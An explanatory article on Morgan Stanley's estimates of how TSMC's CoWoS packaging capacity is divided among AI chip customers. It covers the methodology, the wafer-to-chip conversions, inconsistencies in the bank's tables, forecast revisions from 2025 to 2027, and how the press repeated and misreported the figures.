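# Morgan Stanley's estimates of how TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity is divided among AI chip customers

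## What do the estimates measure, and how are they made?

CoWoS (Chip on Wafer on Substrate) is a packaging process that joins processor dies and memory into one unit. It was developed by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest contract maker of advanced chips. Practically every high-end AI accelerator (a chip built to train or run AI models, such as an NVIDIA GPU or a Google TPU) is made with it, so a shortage of CoWoS has limited how many accelerators the industry can make. TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity or each customer's share. The investment bank Morgan Stanley sends its clients estimates of both, which are now commonly used in place of the missing figures.

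The estimates give the number of 300 mm wafers of CoWoS packaging that NVIDIA, Broadcom, AMD and other customers take in a year. Any figure for the number of accelerators comes from a further calculation with its own assumptions.

### What CoWoS does

A processor running a large AI model is delayed waiting for data unless its memory is very close and connected to it by many wires. Accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. CoWoS places the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of dense wiring that carries data between them, and then attaches the assembly to a substrate that connects it to the circuit board. Each CoWoS wafer holds the interposers for several accelerators. These wafers are separate from the ones on which TSMC makes the processor dies.

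*AI Chip Components*, a methodology from the research group Epoch AI, notes that packaging can't begin until the HBM is available. A processor die stays in inventory until it has both HBM and a slot on a CoWoS line.

TSMC sells three variants, which differ in the interposer. TSMC's *CoWoS®* product page describes them:

- CoWoS-S, in production since 2012, uses a single piece of silicon. It reaches about 2,700 square millimetres, or 3.3 times the "reticle", the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure.
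- CoWoS-R, in volume production since 2023, replaces the silicon with layers of polymer and copper wiring.
- CoWoS-L, in volume production since 2024, embeds small silicon bridges in a moulded layer, so that dense wiring runs only where two chips meet. TSMC recommends it or CoWoS-R for interposers larger than 3.3 reticles.

The first CoWoS-L packages measured 3.5 reticles, and TSMC's 2024 annual report mentions a 5.5-reticle version in development. Wafers stay the same size while packages grow, so the number of chips per wafer tends to fall with each new generation.

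In October 2025, an analyst asked TSMC how much CoWoS capacity would grow in 2026. C.C. Wei, the chairman and chief executive, gave no figure, but said TSMC was working to narrow the gap between demand and supply and would "probably" give an update the next year (*Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2025). In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said packaging capacity was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth", but again gave no figure. TSMC doesn't report its spending on packaging separately either. It groups packaging with testing, mask-making and other items, which together make up 10% to 20% of a budget of $60 billion to $64 billion, or between $6 billion and nearly $13 billion. When a Goldman Sachs analyst asked for the packaging figure alone, Wei declined to give it.

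### The team and its sources

Charlie Chan leads the Morgan Stanley team that produces the estimates. He works in Taiwan with Daniel Yen and Tiffany Yeh, and Daisy Dai works in Hong Kong. The team covers Asian semiconductor companies and publishes the CoWoS tables every few months in reports to clients, usually alongside stock recommendations. The fullest recent version is in *AI Supply Chain* (Chan, Yen and colleagues, 7 May 2026).

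A note under the tables gives the source as "Asian supply chain checks, not from US covering analysts". Supply-chain checks are enquiries among suppliers, equipment makers and customers. The reports do not identify the contacts or give an error range for the results. Joseph Moore, in Morgan Stanley's separate US team, covers NVIDIA, AMD and Broadcom, so the estimate of NVIDIA's wafers comes from people who follow its suppliers, not from him.

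The first page of each report also carries a warning that the bank does business with the companies it covers and "may have a conflict of interest that could affect the objectivity" of its research. According to the disclosures in the May report, Morgan Stanley owned at least 1% of a class of shares in TSMC, the packaging company ASE and the chip-design firm Alchip, and all three were investment-banking clients, as was the chip designer MediaTek. Chan and his team rated the shares of all four "overweight", their most favourable grade. These ties don't show that anyone distorted the wafer counts, but the bank does use the counts as evidence in its arguments about shares. The May report, for example, presents a larger allocation for Google's TPU as good news for MediaTek, which helps to design the chip.

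Morgan Stanley also says in its disclosures that its research is based on public information, and that it does not guarantee that this information is accurate or complete. Outside readers cannot tell how the reliance on public information fits with supplier checks whose details are private.

### From packaging lines to chips

The model starts with capacity, which Chan and colleagues put at 70,000 wafers per month for TSMC at the end of 2025: 40,000 of CoWoS-L, 20,000 of CoWoS-S and 10,000 of CoWoS-R. They put the capacity of outside packaging firms, chiefly ASE (with its subsidiary SPIL) and Amkor, at another 23,000. The split by variant is useful because one variant can run short while another does not. Epoch AI cites industry reports that stocks of CoWoS-S built up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L, which NVIDIA's Blackwell chips need, stayed in short supply.

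The team then assigns each customer an allocation of wafers for a year, again divided by supplier and variant. NVIDIA's allocation for 2026 is 875,000 wafers, including 650,000 CoWoS-L wafers from TSMC. The rows do not always add up to the customer's total. NVIDIA's rows sum to 845,000 wafers (680,000 at TSMC, 135,000 at Amkor and 30,000 at ASE/SPIL), and the report does not explain the other 30,000.

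A "customer" here is often a go-between. Google's TPUs are custom chips, designed for one cloud company with the help of a partner, and their wafers appear under the partners' names, Broadcom and MediaTek. Amazon's Trainium wafers sit under Alchip and under Annapurna, Amazon's own chip unit. A reader who wants Google's or Amazon's total has to go one step further down, to the table in which the team divides the wafers among products. There each product also gets a figure for chips per wafer, the number of accelerator packages that one CoWoS wafer yields. The conversion is then a single multiplication:

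**implied shipments = allocation × chips per wafer**

For NVIDIA's B300, 390,000 wafers at 14 chips each make 5.46 million chips. For its successor, Rubin, 260,000 wafers at 8 chips each make 2.08 million. The main rows for 2026 in the May report are these:

| Product | CoWoS wafers | Chips per wafer | Implied shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA B300 | 390,000 | 14 | 5.46 million |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 260,000 | 8 | 2.08 million |
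| NVIDIA H200 | 75,000 | 27 | 2.03 million |
| NVIDIA Vera (a CPU) | 90,000 | 23 | 2.07 million |
| Google TPU v7p | 145,000 | 16 | 2.32 million |
| Google TPU v8i | 80,000 | 12 | 0.96 million |
| Google TPU v8t | 40,000 | 20 | 0.80 million |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 100,000 | 17 | 1.70 million |
| AMD MI400 | 65,000 | 10 | 0.65 million |

The team's table lists a total of 21.2 million chips, but its rows, including a few small products left out here, add up to only 18.4 million. About 2.1 million of those are Vera CPUs.

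The team uses its shipment estimates to calculate demand for other parts. Each B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, so 5.46 million of them need about 1.57 billion gigabytes. Each also contains two processor dies of 850 square millimetres. The team calculates that these dies require 433,000 processor wafers, which at $21,945 each would bring TSMC $9.5 billion in revenue. (This implies about 25 usable dies per wafer, but the table does not include the yield assumption.) Any error in the wafer allocation or the number of chips per wafer therefore also affects the forecasts for memory demand and TSMC's revenue.

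The same chain of calculations also works in reverse. *2026 Outlook*, a January presentation by Chan, Yen and colleagues (2026), starts with the 10 gigawatts of NVIDIA systems that OpenAI had announced. At 220 kilowatts per rack, that is about 45,000 racks, containing 3.27 million Rubin chips. At eight chips per wafer, those chips require 409,000 CoWoS wafers, and the presentation assigns a third of them to 2027.

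The Taiwanese writer 謝 (2026) reported in *Google TPU v10 不再是單一贏家* that by late August the team had revised its totals again, to 1.394 million wafers of CoWoS demand in 2026 and 2.694 million in 2027. 謝 cautioned that these are a broker's estimates, useful more as a sign that packaging, memory and wafer supply must all grow together than as exact forecasts.

### How much hangs on chips per wafer

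The estimate for Google's TPU v8i, code-named Sunfish, shows how a change in chips per wafer can alter the implied output even when the wafer allocation stays the same. In January, Chan and colleagues listed the chip, then labelled TPU v7e, at 80,000 wafers and 16 chips per wafer, which makes 1.28 million chips. In May they kept the 80,000 wafers but assumed 12 chips per wafer, which cut the implied output by a quarter, to 0.96 million. The number of processor wafers they derived from that output also fell, from 96,000 to 72,000. A larger package would explain the change, but the May report's list of revisions covers only wafer allocations, so anyone who followed just the customer table would have missed it.

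The May table lists the same number of processor dies, the same die size and eight stacks of HBM for both Rubin and the B300, yet it lists 14 B300s per wafer and only 8 Rubins. Additional dies on the interposer or an allowance for early failures might account for the gap, but the table doesn't show whether either does. At 14 chips per wafer, Rubin's 260,000 wafers would make 3.64 million chips instead of 2.08 million.

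Epoch AI instead estimates the size of each interposer from the dies and memory stacks that have to fit on it, calculates how many interposers fit on a 300 mm wafer, and then applies a separate yield to account for packages that fail. It assumes that 95% to 99% of CoWoS-S packages survive, and a somewhat lower share of CoWoS-L packages. Each input is a range, so the result is also a range. Morgan Stanley's figure for chips per wafer is a single whole number, and readers cannot tell whether it already accounts for failed packages.

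### Monthly rates and yearly wafers

Press reports often quote CoWoS capacity in wafers per month at the end of a year. When capacity is rising fast, multiplying that figure by twelve greatly overstates the year's total capacity.

Chan and colleagues put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 32,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 70,000 at the end of 2025, and both figures also appear in a later Morgan Stanley chart. TSMC reached the higher rate only in December 2025. If capacity rose in a straight line, it averaged 51,000 wafers a month over the year, for a total of about 612,000. Multiplying the year-end rate by 12 would give 840,000, which is 37% higher.

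The yearly total assumes that monthly capacity rises in a straight line between year-end figures, which is a guess. Epoch AI makes the same assumption and acknowledges it. If most of the new equipment started up in the autumn, the true total was lower. Packaging lines can also stand partly idle, which makes output lower than capacity. The May report puts capacity, including that of outside packaging firms, at 38,000 wafers a month at the start of 2025 and 93,000 at the end. A straight line between those figures gives 786,000 wafers for the year, but the team assigned 690,000 to customers.

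Chan and his team's CoWoS chart shows only capacity, but they give both capacity and production for SoIC, a newer TSMC process that stacks dies on top of one another. Their 2026 figures for SoIC are 14,000 wafers a month of capacity and 10,000 of production. They explain that new SoIC equipment takes six months or more to qualify, longer than CoWoS equipment.

Epoch AI assumes a further delay of about eight weeks between packaging and the sale of the finished accelerator, so many chips that go through a CoWoS line in November and December reach buyers the following year. "Implied shipments" for 2026 are therefore closer to the number of chips the lines can package in 2026 than to the number customers receive by 31 December.

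### Why wafers do not measure computing power

The table above shows about two million chips each for the H200 and Rubin, but the H200, an older and smaller product, uses 75,000 wafers while Rubin uses 260,000. Rubin is therefore more than three times as large a programme when measured in wafers, but about the same size when measured in chips. Neither figure measures computing power, which depends on what each chip can do. A customer's share of CoWoS wafers is therefore not the same as its share of the world's accelerators, still less its share of computing capacity.

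Some of the capacity does not go to accelerators. Of NVIDIA's 875,000 wafers for 2026, the May report assigns 90,000 to the Vera CPU and 60,000 to a row marked "Spectrum/CPX", which includes network switch chips and has no shipment figure. Together they make up 17% of the allocation. January's product table had no separate row for these 150,000 wafers, and a reader who multiplied NVIDIA's whole allocation by the number of GPU chips per wafer would have overcounted accelerators by more than a million.

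The share going to chips other than accelerators is growing. The May report raises AMD's bookings at ASE/SPIL from 30,000 wafers to 50,000 because of Venice, a server CPU. In August, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reported that Morgan Stanley expected demand for processors to run AI agents to increase AMD's use of CoWoS further in 2027 and reduce NVIDIA's share. AMD's share in the customer table could therefore rise even if it makes no more accelerators than before.

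## What do the figures for 2023 to 2026 say, and how have they changed?

Chan and colleagues' table of 7 May 2026 puts demand for CoWoS at 117,000 wafers in 2023 and 1.479 million in 2026, more than twelve times as many. NVIDIA accounts for more than half of the wafers in every year since 2024. The figures below are in thousands of wafers, and those for 2026 are forecasts.

| Customer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
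|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 53 | 200 | 425 | 875 |
| Broadcom | 23 | 68 | 85 | 290 |
| AMD | 7 | 40 | 60 | 130 |
| Amazon, through Annapurna | – | – | 60 | 62 |
| Amazon, through Alchip | 9 | 16 | 5 | 26 |
| MediaTek | – | – | – | 40 |
| Marvell | 1 | 18 | 15 | 17 |
| Xilinx (owned by AMD) | 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| GUC (a chip-design firm) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| Others | 20 | 10 | 19 | 15 |
| **Total as printed** | **117** | **370** | **690** | **1,479** |

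The columns for 2023 and 2024 show the estimates the team made in 2026 for those years, not what it forecast at the time.

NVIDIA's share rose from 45% in 2023 to 62% in 2025, and the team expected 59% in 2026. Broadcom's share fell from 20% to 12% in 2025, and the team expected it to return to 20% in 2026. The 2025 dip fits a Morgan Stanley note from early that year, described in Saleem's article *Morgan Stanley* on the technology site Wccftech. According to the note, AMD and Broadcom were giving up CoWoS-S capacity because demand for their chips was weak, and NVIDIA had asked TSMC to convert it to CoWoS-L for a Blackwell product, the GB300A. The team's capacity figures are consistent with this shift, with TSMC's CoWoS-S lines shrinking from 23,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 20,000 a year later, while CoWoS-L grew from 6,000 to 40,000.

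AMD's weakness didn't last. By late July 2025 the team had raised its 2025 CoWoS-S estimate for AMD from 50,000 wafers to 60,000, because it expected regular orders for the MI308, AMD's chip for the Chinese market (GMT8Press' *Morgan Stanley AI Supply Chain Tracking*). AMD's row above shows the higher number.

### The companies behind the design partners

Google has no row of its own, but the product table in the May report shows how many of Broadcom's and MediaTek's wafers are for Google's TPUs. In 2026, TPUs account for 225,000 of Broadcom's 290,000 wafers and all 40,000 of MediaTek's. The total of 265,000 is 18% of world demand, which makes Google the second-largest user of CoWoS after NVIDIA, with twice as many wafers as AMD.

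The other 65,000 Broadcom wafers are harder to match to a customer. In 2025, GMT8Press named Meta and OpenAI as the other companies for which Broadcom was reserving capacity. In January 2026, Chan and colleagues listed 30,000 wafers for a Meta chip and 10,000 for OpenAI's first chip, Titan. Both rows were gone by May, but OpenAI's returned in *Build for Future AI Infrastructure*, a presentation of 4 June (Chan, Yen and colleagues, 2026), with the overall total unchanged. In the May version, 155,000 wafers, about a tenth of the total, are not assigned to any listed product. Broadcom's 65,000 are the largest part of these, followed by 55,000 of AMD's, most of them for its Venice server CPU.

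Amazon's two rows add up to 88,000 wafers for 2026, but the text of the same report gives 100,000 for Amazon's Trainium chips, 70,000 at TSMC and 30,000 at ASE. The missing 12,000 are probably in Marvell's row, which includes exactly that many CoWoS-R wafers at TSMC. Morgan Stanley had earlier expected Marvell to reserve capacity for a Trainium chip and for Microsoft's Maia 300, and Marvell's remaining 5,000 wafers match the Maia 300 figure in the product table. Morgan Stanley doesn't confirm any of this, but if these inferences are right, hardly any of Marvell's allocation is for customers other than Amazon and Microsoft.

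### TSMC and the outside packaging firms

The totals cover all CoWoS-type packaging, including work by ASE/SPIL and Amkor, but are often cited as TSMC's alone. The Chinese trade publication 半导体行业观察, in *谁在抢CoWoS？* (2026), took NVIDIA's allocation from a chart of worldwide demand and concluded that NVIDIA had booked more than half of TSMC's CoWoS. GMT8Press made the opposite mistake in 2025 when it gave NVIDIA's orders for 2026 as 510,000 wafers, which was only TSMC's part of the estimated 595,000.

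The supplier rows in the May table allow a rough separation for 2026:

| Customer | At TSMC | At outside firms |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 680,000 | 165,000 |
| Broadcom | 260,000 | 30,000 |
| AMD | 80,000 | 50,000 |
| MediaTek | 40,000 | 0 |
| Amazon, through Annapurna | 32,000 | 30,000 |
| Marvell | 17,000 | 0 |
| **Sum** | **1,109,000** | **275,000** |

Another 95,000 wafers have no listed supplier, so outside firms handle at least 19% of the 2026 total, compared with about 5% (37,000 wafers) in 2025. TSMC could not package all 1.479 million wafers itself, based on the team's capacity figures. If its lines grew steadily from 70,000 wafers a month to 120,000 over 2026, they could process about 1.14 million.

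NVIDIA sends only CoWoS-S and CoWoS-R work outside TSMC. All 650,000 of its CoWoS-L wafers, the variant its main GPUs need, stay at TSMC. AMD, by contrast, has booked 50,000 wafers at ASE/SPIL, all CoWoS-L.

The outside share can also shrink at short notice. Before May the team expected Amkor to take some of the TPU packaging that TSMC had no room for, 30,000 wafers for Broadcom and 10,000 for MediaTek. In May it reassigned all 40,000 to TSMC, saying TSMC was now winning all the TPU work. The same table still lists 30,000 Broadcom wafers at ASE/SPIL, so either those are for a different chip or the team failed to update that row.

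### Sums that do not match

In January, NVIDIA's supplier rows for 2026 were already 30,000 wafers short of its total. Counting ASE/SPIL's 30,000 wafers twice would explain the gap, because the 165,000 wafers at outside firms already include them, and adding them again gives exactly 875,000. But NVIDIA's products in the May report also add up to 875,000, so the mistake may be in the supplier rows instead.

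Some other figures disagree too:

- The customer rows for 2024 add up to 363,000 wafers, against a printed total of 370,000. For 2025 they add up to 681,000, against 690,000.
- One chart in the May report puts TSMC's capacity at the end of 2026 at 120,000 wafers a month. Another, which splits it by variant, adds up to 125,000.
- Customers' demand for 2024 is about 10% more than the lines could have processed if capacity rose steadily between the team's year-end figures (336,000 wafers). Capacity may have grown early in the year, or some of the "demand" may have gone unmet.
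- In April 2026 the team expected MediaTek to ship 400,000 TPUs that year, according to Wallstreetcn's *Morgan Stanley: Addressing Five Core Questions on Asia's AI Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2026). The product tables in January and May both imply 800,000. The delay between packaging and delivery could account for some of this, since production was due to start only in the second half of the year.

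Apart from the MediaTek figure and the 2024 capacity gap, these differences are about 4% or less. The team's revisions to its forecast were much larger.

### How the forecast for 2026 moved

| Date of estimate | Total for 2026 | NVIDIA | NVIDIA's share | TSMC's monthly rate, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of July 2025 | about 880,000 (implied) | 580,000 | 66% | 93,000 |
| Late July 2025 | about 1,000,000 | 595,000 | 60% | – |
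| 17 November 2025 | – | – | – | 120,000–130,000 |
| 8 January 2026 | 1,461,000 | 875,000 | 60% | 125,000 |
| 7 May 2026 | 1,479,000 | 875,000 | 59% | 120,000 |
| June 2026 | 1,384,000 or 1,394,000 | 780,000 | 56% | – |
| September 2026 | – | – | – | 130,000 |

Zhitong Finance's *The AI supply chain is being dismantled again* (2025) reported how Morgan Stanley's team changed its estimates after meeting about 20 companies, industry experts and investors in Taiwan and Beijing around the start of July 2025. The team kept its estimate for NVIDIA at 580,000 wafers but moved some of them from CoWoS-S to CoWoS-L. It raised its estimate for Broadcom to 110,000 because of a Meta chip, and for Alchip from 30,000 to 40,000 because of Trainium3.

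By the end of that month, the estimated total had risen to about a million wafers, including 595,000 for NVIDIA (SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025)). Most of the increase came from companies other than NVIDIA. Morgan Stanley now estimated that Broadcom would reserve 145,000 wafers, plus some at ASE/SPIL for Google, and that Alchip would reserve 50,000. It also expected MediaTek to begin ordering in the second half of 2026.

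The largest change came over the following winter. In November the team raised its estimate of TSMC's capacity at the end of 2026 from 100,000 wafers a month to at least 120,000–130,000. According to Deep News' *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast* (2025), NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had visited Taiwan to secure capacity for Rubin, and TSMC had decided to make another 20,000 wafers of 3-nanometre chips a month. Those chips would need packaging, so the team inferred that CoWoS capacity had to grow as well. The new estimate rested partly on that inference, and it depended on TSMC finishing the buildings and installing the equipment on time.

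In January the updated customer table put NVIDIA's allocation at 875,000 wafers, 47% more than in late July. NVIDIA's share of that work at TSMC grew by a third, from 510,000 to 680,000 wafers, and the amount at outside firms more than doubled from about 80,000. Broadcom's allocation rose even faster, to 280,000. Chan and colleagues cited continued strong demand for AI as the reason for TSMC's expansion, but they gave no separate reason for the increase of 280,000 wafers in NVIDIA's allocation.

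The changes in May were small and came with more explanation. The total rose by 18,000 wafers:

- AMD gained 20,000 for Venice.
- MediaTek gained 10,000, as TSMC gave more capacity to its TPU.
- Amazon's Annapurna row gained 12,000 and its Alchip row lost 4,000, as Amazon moved from Trainium2 to Trainium3.
- Marvell lost 20,000, all of it at ASE/SPIL. The team gave no reason, but a row of 20,000 wafers for Trainium2.5 disappeared from the product table at the same time.

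The "old" column in the May table lists 290,000 wafers for Broadcom and 30,000 for MediaTek, but January's figures were 280,000 and 40,000. Morgan Stanley must have moved 10,000 wafers from MediaTek to Broadcom in its estimates between the two reports, so comparing two of its reports can miss changes made in between.

Morgan Stanley first cut its estimate in June. The 4 June presentation still put the total at 1.479 million wafers. On 27 June 快科技's *台积电订单排名出炉* (2026) reported 1.394 million without mentioning that this was lower than before, and 謝 repeated the figure in August. 半导体行业观察 gave 1.384 million for what it called key customers, including 780,000 for NVIDIA. On those figures, NVIDIA's allocation fell by 95,000 wafers, or 11%, while the total for all other customers stayed at 604,000, the same as in May. The slightly higher total in 快科技 may include a small customer that the other count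 leaves out.

The cut doesn't seem to have affected NVIDIA's main GPUs. 快科技 put the company's CoWoS-L allocation for 2027 at 910,000 wafers (the article gives the unit as chips, but only wafers make sense), up 40% from 2026. That implies 650,000 CoWoS-L wafers in 2026, the same as the May estimate, so the cut must have been to CoWoS-S and CoWoS-R. Older GPUs such as the H200, which use CoWoS-S, may account for it, though neither outlet gives a reason.

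NVIDIA's share changed little through most of these revisions. Between late July 2025 and January 2026, its wafers rose by 47% and the total by 46%, so its share stayed at 60%. After the cut, it was 56%. The only large change was the fall from 66% during July 2025, when the team added wafers for almost every other customer. Anyone who used NVIDIA's wafer count to estimate GPU output after that would have had to raise the estimate by almost half within six months, even though the share stayed the same.

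### The outlook for 2027

The team forecasts 2.694 million wafers for 2027, 93% more than for 2026. In April it expected TSMC to reach 160,000–170,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027. On 27 May, Chan, Yen and colleagues raised this to 200,000 in *Taiwan Computex preview*, citing demand for GPUs and CPUs and possible competition from other packaging methods. They had found that TSMC was using space at its Chiayi site for CoWoS that it had planned for SoIC, its die-stacking process, and was converting part of an older chip factory to make interposers.

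Outside firms would add another 80,000 wafers a month. If capacity grows steadily from 170,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 280,000 at the end of 2027, the industry can process 2.7 million wafers in 2027, almost exactly the forecast demand. That leaves almost no room for late equipment or idle lines. By the same calculation, the team assigned customers only 88% of capacity for 2025.

NVIDIA's allocation grows to 1.2 million wafers in the version that 半导体行业观察 reported, but its share drops to 45%, the same as in 2023. AMD gains the most, with its allocation rising from 130,000 wafers to about 530,000 and its share from 9% to 20%, according to Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027*. Much of that is for server CPUs. The team expects AMD to ship 6.75 million Venice processors in 2027, compared with 5.75 million of NVIDIA's Vera (TechNews' *大摩預估 AMD Venice 出貨量將超車輝達 Vera*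 (2026)). The remaining customers' combined allocation roughly doubles. Google is a large part of this group. In April, the team forecast 6 million TPUs for 2027, including 2.5 million through MediaTek.

In September the team extended its capacity forecast to 2028. Morgan Stanley's US internet analyst, Brian Nowak, had predicted that growth in the largest cloud companies' capital spending would slow from about 60% in 2027 to about 12% in 2028, and investors worried that chip orders would slow too. Chan's team disagreed, forecasting that TSMC would reach 260,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2028 and that average capacity for all packaging of this type, including Intel's, would grow by half (金融界's *大摩回击“AI资本开支见顶论”* (2026)).

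Forecasts for individual products in 2027 have been less steady. In June Morgan Stanley expected 1.2 million Trainium3 chips and 600,000 of the newer Trainium4. By August its Trainium3 forecast was 2.38 million. In early December it cut this to 2 million because components and TSMC's 3-nanometre production were in short supply, as Faisal (2026) reported in *Morgan Stanley Trims Amazon's 2027 Trainium3 Forecast to 2 Million Chips*.

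## Who relies on the estimates, and do other analysts agree?

Morgan Stanley writes its CoWoS tables for clients and marks their copies "Not for redistribution without written consent", so most people who quote the numbers have probably never seen the tables. Taiwanese and Chinese financial outlets are usually the first to summarise a report, and they present it as news about shares. For example, the headline of TechNews' *預期將調升 2026 年營收與資本支出，大摩給台積電 2,888 元目標價* (2026) gives the bank's new target price for TSMC. Financial sites translate such summaries into English. Trade publications draw on the translations, or on a chart that someone has posted on X, and a few researchers use the numbers in their own models.

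Some errors come from translation. In November 2024 the brokerage platform LongPort put TSMC's CoWoS capacity for that year at 3.7 million wafers, ten times Morgan Stanley's 370,000. Chinese counts large numbers in units of ten thousand, so 370,000 is written as 37 units, and someone probably misplaced a digit when converting it. A July 2025 translation on the trading platform Webull describes a Morgan Stanley chart with the words "TSMC expects to produce 5.1 million chips in 2025". The forecast is the bank's, but readers would take it for TSMC's own guidance.

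The English-language trade press often takes its figures directly from posts on X. In February 2025 Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025* credited its data to Morgan Stanley "via @Jukanlosreve", an X account. The data showed NVIDIA using 535,000 of the 688,000 wafers on which TSMC would make AI processor dies that year. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA to Consume 77% of Silicon Wafers Dedicated to AI Accelerators* (2025) soon repeated the percentage. It does not refer to CoWoS wafers, and Morgan Stanley's later CoWoS table puts NVIDIA's 2025 share at 62%.

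### How "60% for NVIDIA" travelled

In late July 2025 Morgan Stanley's team forecast demand for about a million CoWoS wafers in 2026 and expected NVIDIA to account for 595,000 of them, or 60%. SemiMedia published a fairly complete summary on 31 July, with both numbers and the split between TSMC and the outside packaging firms, but it didn't name the analysts or give the date of their report. It also used "demand" and "total capacity" interchangeably in one sentence, and its headline described NVIDIA's 60% as a share of "supply".

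Of NVIDIA's wafers, GMT8Press reported only the 510,000 at TSMC. It left out the wafers at outside firms and the world total, so its readers could not work out the 60%. It presented the numbers as TSMC's "capacity plan" and stated as fact that Broadcom "has reserved" 145,000 wafers, which was the bank's estimate of Broadcom's orders. The article also had no date. By January 2026 NVIDIA's 60% meant 875,000 wafers, so anyone who came across an undated "60%" that winter could not tell which wafer count it referred to.

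DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication that makes its own forecasts, made similar claims. In *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*, Zuhair reported its figure of 800,000 to 850,000 wafers for NVIDIA and described it as more than half of TSMC's CoWoS production. Despite the headline, the figure covered only 2026. 半导体行业观察 later described Morgan Stanley's worldwide figures as TSMC's too. This mistake makes little difference to NVIDIA's share, which in the May 2026 table is 59% of all CoWoS wafers and roughly 56% to 62% of TSMC's, depending on how many of the wafers without a listed supplier are TSMC's.

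### What people do with the numbers

Morgan Stanley's US analysts use the Asian team's checks. According to Investing.com's *Alphabet could see billions in added revenue from TPU sales* (2025), Chan's team had raised its forecast of TPU production from about 3 million to about 5 million for 2027, and from about 3.2 million to about 7 million for 2028. Brian Nowak, who covers Alphabet, took the increase as a hint that Google might sell TPUs to other companies' data centres. He estimated that every 500,000 sold could add about $13 billion to Alphabet's 2027 revenue.

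Nowak's estimate works out to $26,000 a chip, roughly twice the $12,000 that Epoch AI estimates Google pays for a TPU v7. It also depends on how many TPUs Google sells rather than keeps, which supplier checks can't show. The 2 million extra chips for 2027 would bring in $52 billion if Google sold them all, but Nowak expected most of them to go to Google's own AI work and its cloud business.

Trade journalists mostly use the shares to say who is winning. Under its 77% headline, Tom's Hardware reported that Amazon, AMD and Google were losing share, though it noted that AMD's wafer count would not necessarily fall. Yang wrote in an August 2026 headline that a shift in packaging could "trim Nvidia's allocation", but Morgan Stanley expected NVIDIA's wafer count to grow by about half in 2027 even as its share shrank.

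The research group Epoch AI has used Morgan Stanley's estimates more cautiously. It bases its own estimates of chip sales mainly on companies' revenue and disclosures, but Amazon had disclosed no volumes for Trainium3. Epoch AI called a Morgan Stanley forecast from February 2025 the "most useful public anchor" it could find. The forecast was for about 180,000 Trainium3 chips and 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. Epoch AI considered it "quite uncertain" because of its age, and left Trainium3 out of its model. It also uses figures from SemiWiki, TrendForce and DIGITIMES, rather than Morgan Stanley's, for TSMC's total CoWoS capacity.

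An academic paper, de Vries-Gao's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), relies much more heavily on packaging estimates. It estimates how much electricity AI hardware uses, which the companies that run it don't disclose. De Vries-Gao started from TSMC's CoWoS capacity because analysts broadly agreed about it, then multiplied wafers by chips per wafer and by each chip's power rating. He concluded that AI systems made in 2023 and 2024 could draw between 5.3 and 9.4 gigawatts in 2025, and offered the result for use in energy planning and policy.

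He assumed seven Blackwell chips per wafer instead of Morgan Stanley's 14, because 14 would mean that CoWoS-L, then a new process with known yield problems, wasted no more packages than the mature CoWoS-S. His assumption gave 301,000 chips instead of 602,000 from the 43,000 wafers he assigned to Blackwell in 2024. Each chip uses up to 1,000 watts, so the difference is at most 0.3 gigawatts, compared with a total of 3.8 gigawatts for NVIDIA's and AMD's chips. In later years, when Blackwell made up most of NVIDIA's output, assuming seven would have cut the estimate of that output by almost half.

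### Rival forecasts

In June 2025 DIGITIMES forecast 1.313 million wafers for 2026, about 30% more than Morgan Stanley did a month later. However, DIGITIMES was counting capacity, while Morgan Stanley was estimating demand. The DIGITIMES total also included "CoWoS-like" packaging, which made up 28% of it and includes work by SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese firm with orders from Huawei. Excluding CoWoS-like packaging, the DIGITIMES forecast was about 945,000 wafers.

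That is almost exactly what TSMC could process by DIGITIMES' own figures, if its capacity grew steadily from about 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 88,000 at the end of 2026. Morgan Stanley's forecast at the time for the end of 2026 was 93,000 wafers a month. The two forecasts for TSMC were therefore only about 6% apart, and most of the gap in the totals came from differences in what the two firms counted.

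UBS's estimate for NVIDIA was higher than Morgan Stanley's. Wccftech reported in 2025 that UBS expected NVIDIA to need 678,000 wafers in 2026, compared with Morgan Stanley's July estimate of 595,000. Wccftech's source was Jukan, the X account from which Tom's Hardware had taken Morgan Stanley's data.

The JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley forecasts closest in time appeared within a day of each other in January 2026. Deep News' *JPMorgan Raises TPU Forecast Again on CoWoS Capacity Support* (2026) gives JPMorgan's figures.

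| | JPMorgan | Morgan Stanley |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, wafers for 2026 | 700,000 | 875,000 |
| Broadcom, wafers for 2026 | 230,000 | 280,000 |
| AMD, wafers for 2026 | 90,000 | 110,000 |
| MediaTek, wafers for 2026 | 18,000 | 40,000 |
| TSMC's monthly rate, end of 2026 | 115,000 | 125,000 |

Morgan Stanley's estimates are higher in every row. The difference is 26% for the four customers combined but only 9% for TSMC's monthly rate. Differing estimates for outside packaging firms probably explain much of this. JPMorgan expected those firms to add 12,000 to 15,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, while Morgan Stanley's May chart shows 50,000. JPMorgan's figure covers only the step of placing dies on the interposer, and Morgan Stanley may use a wider definition.

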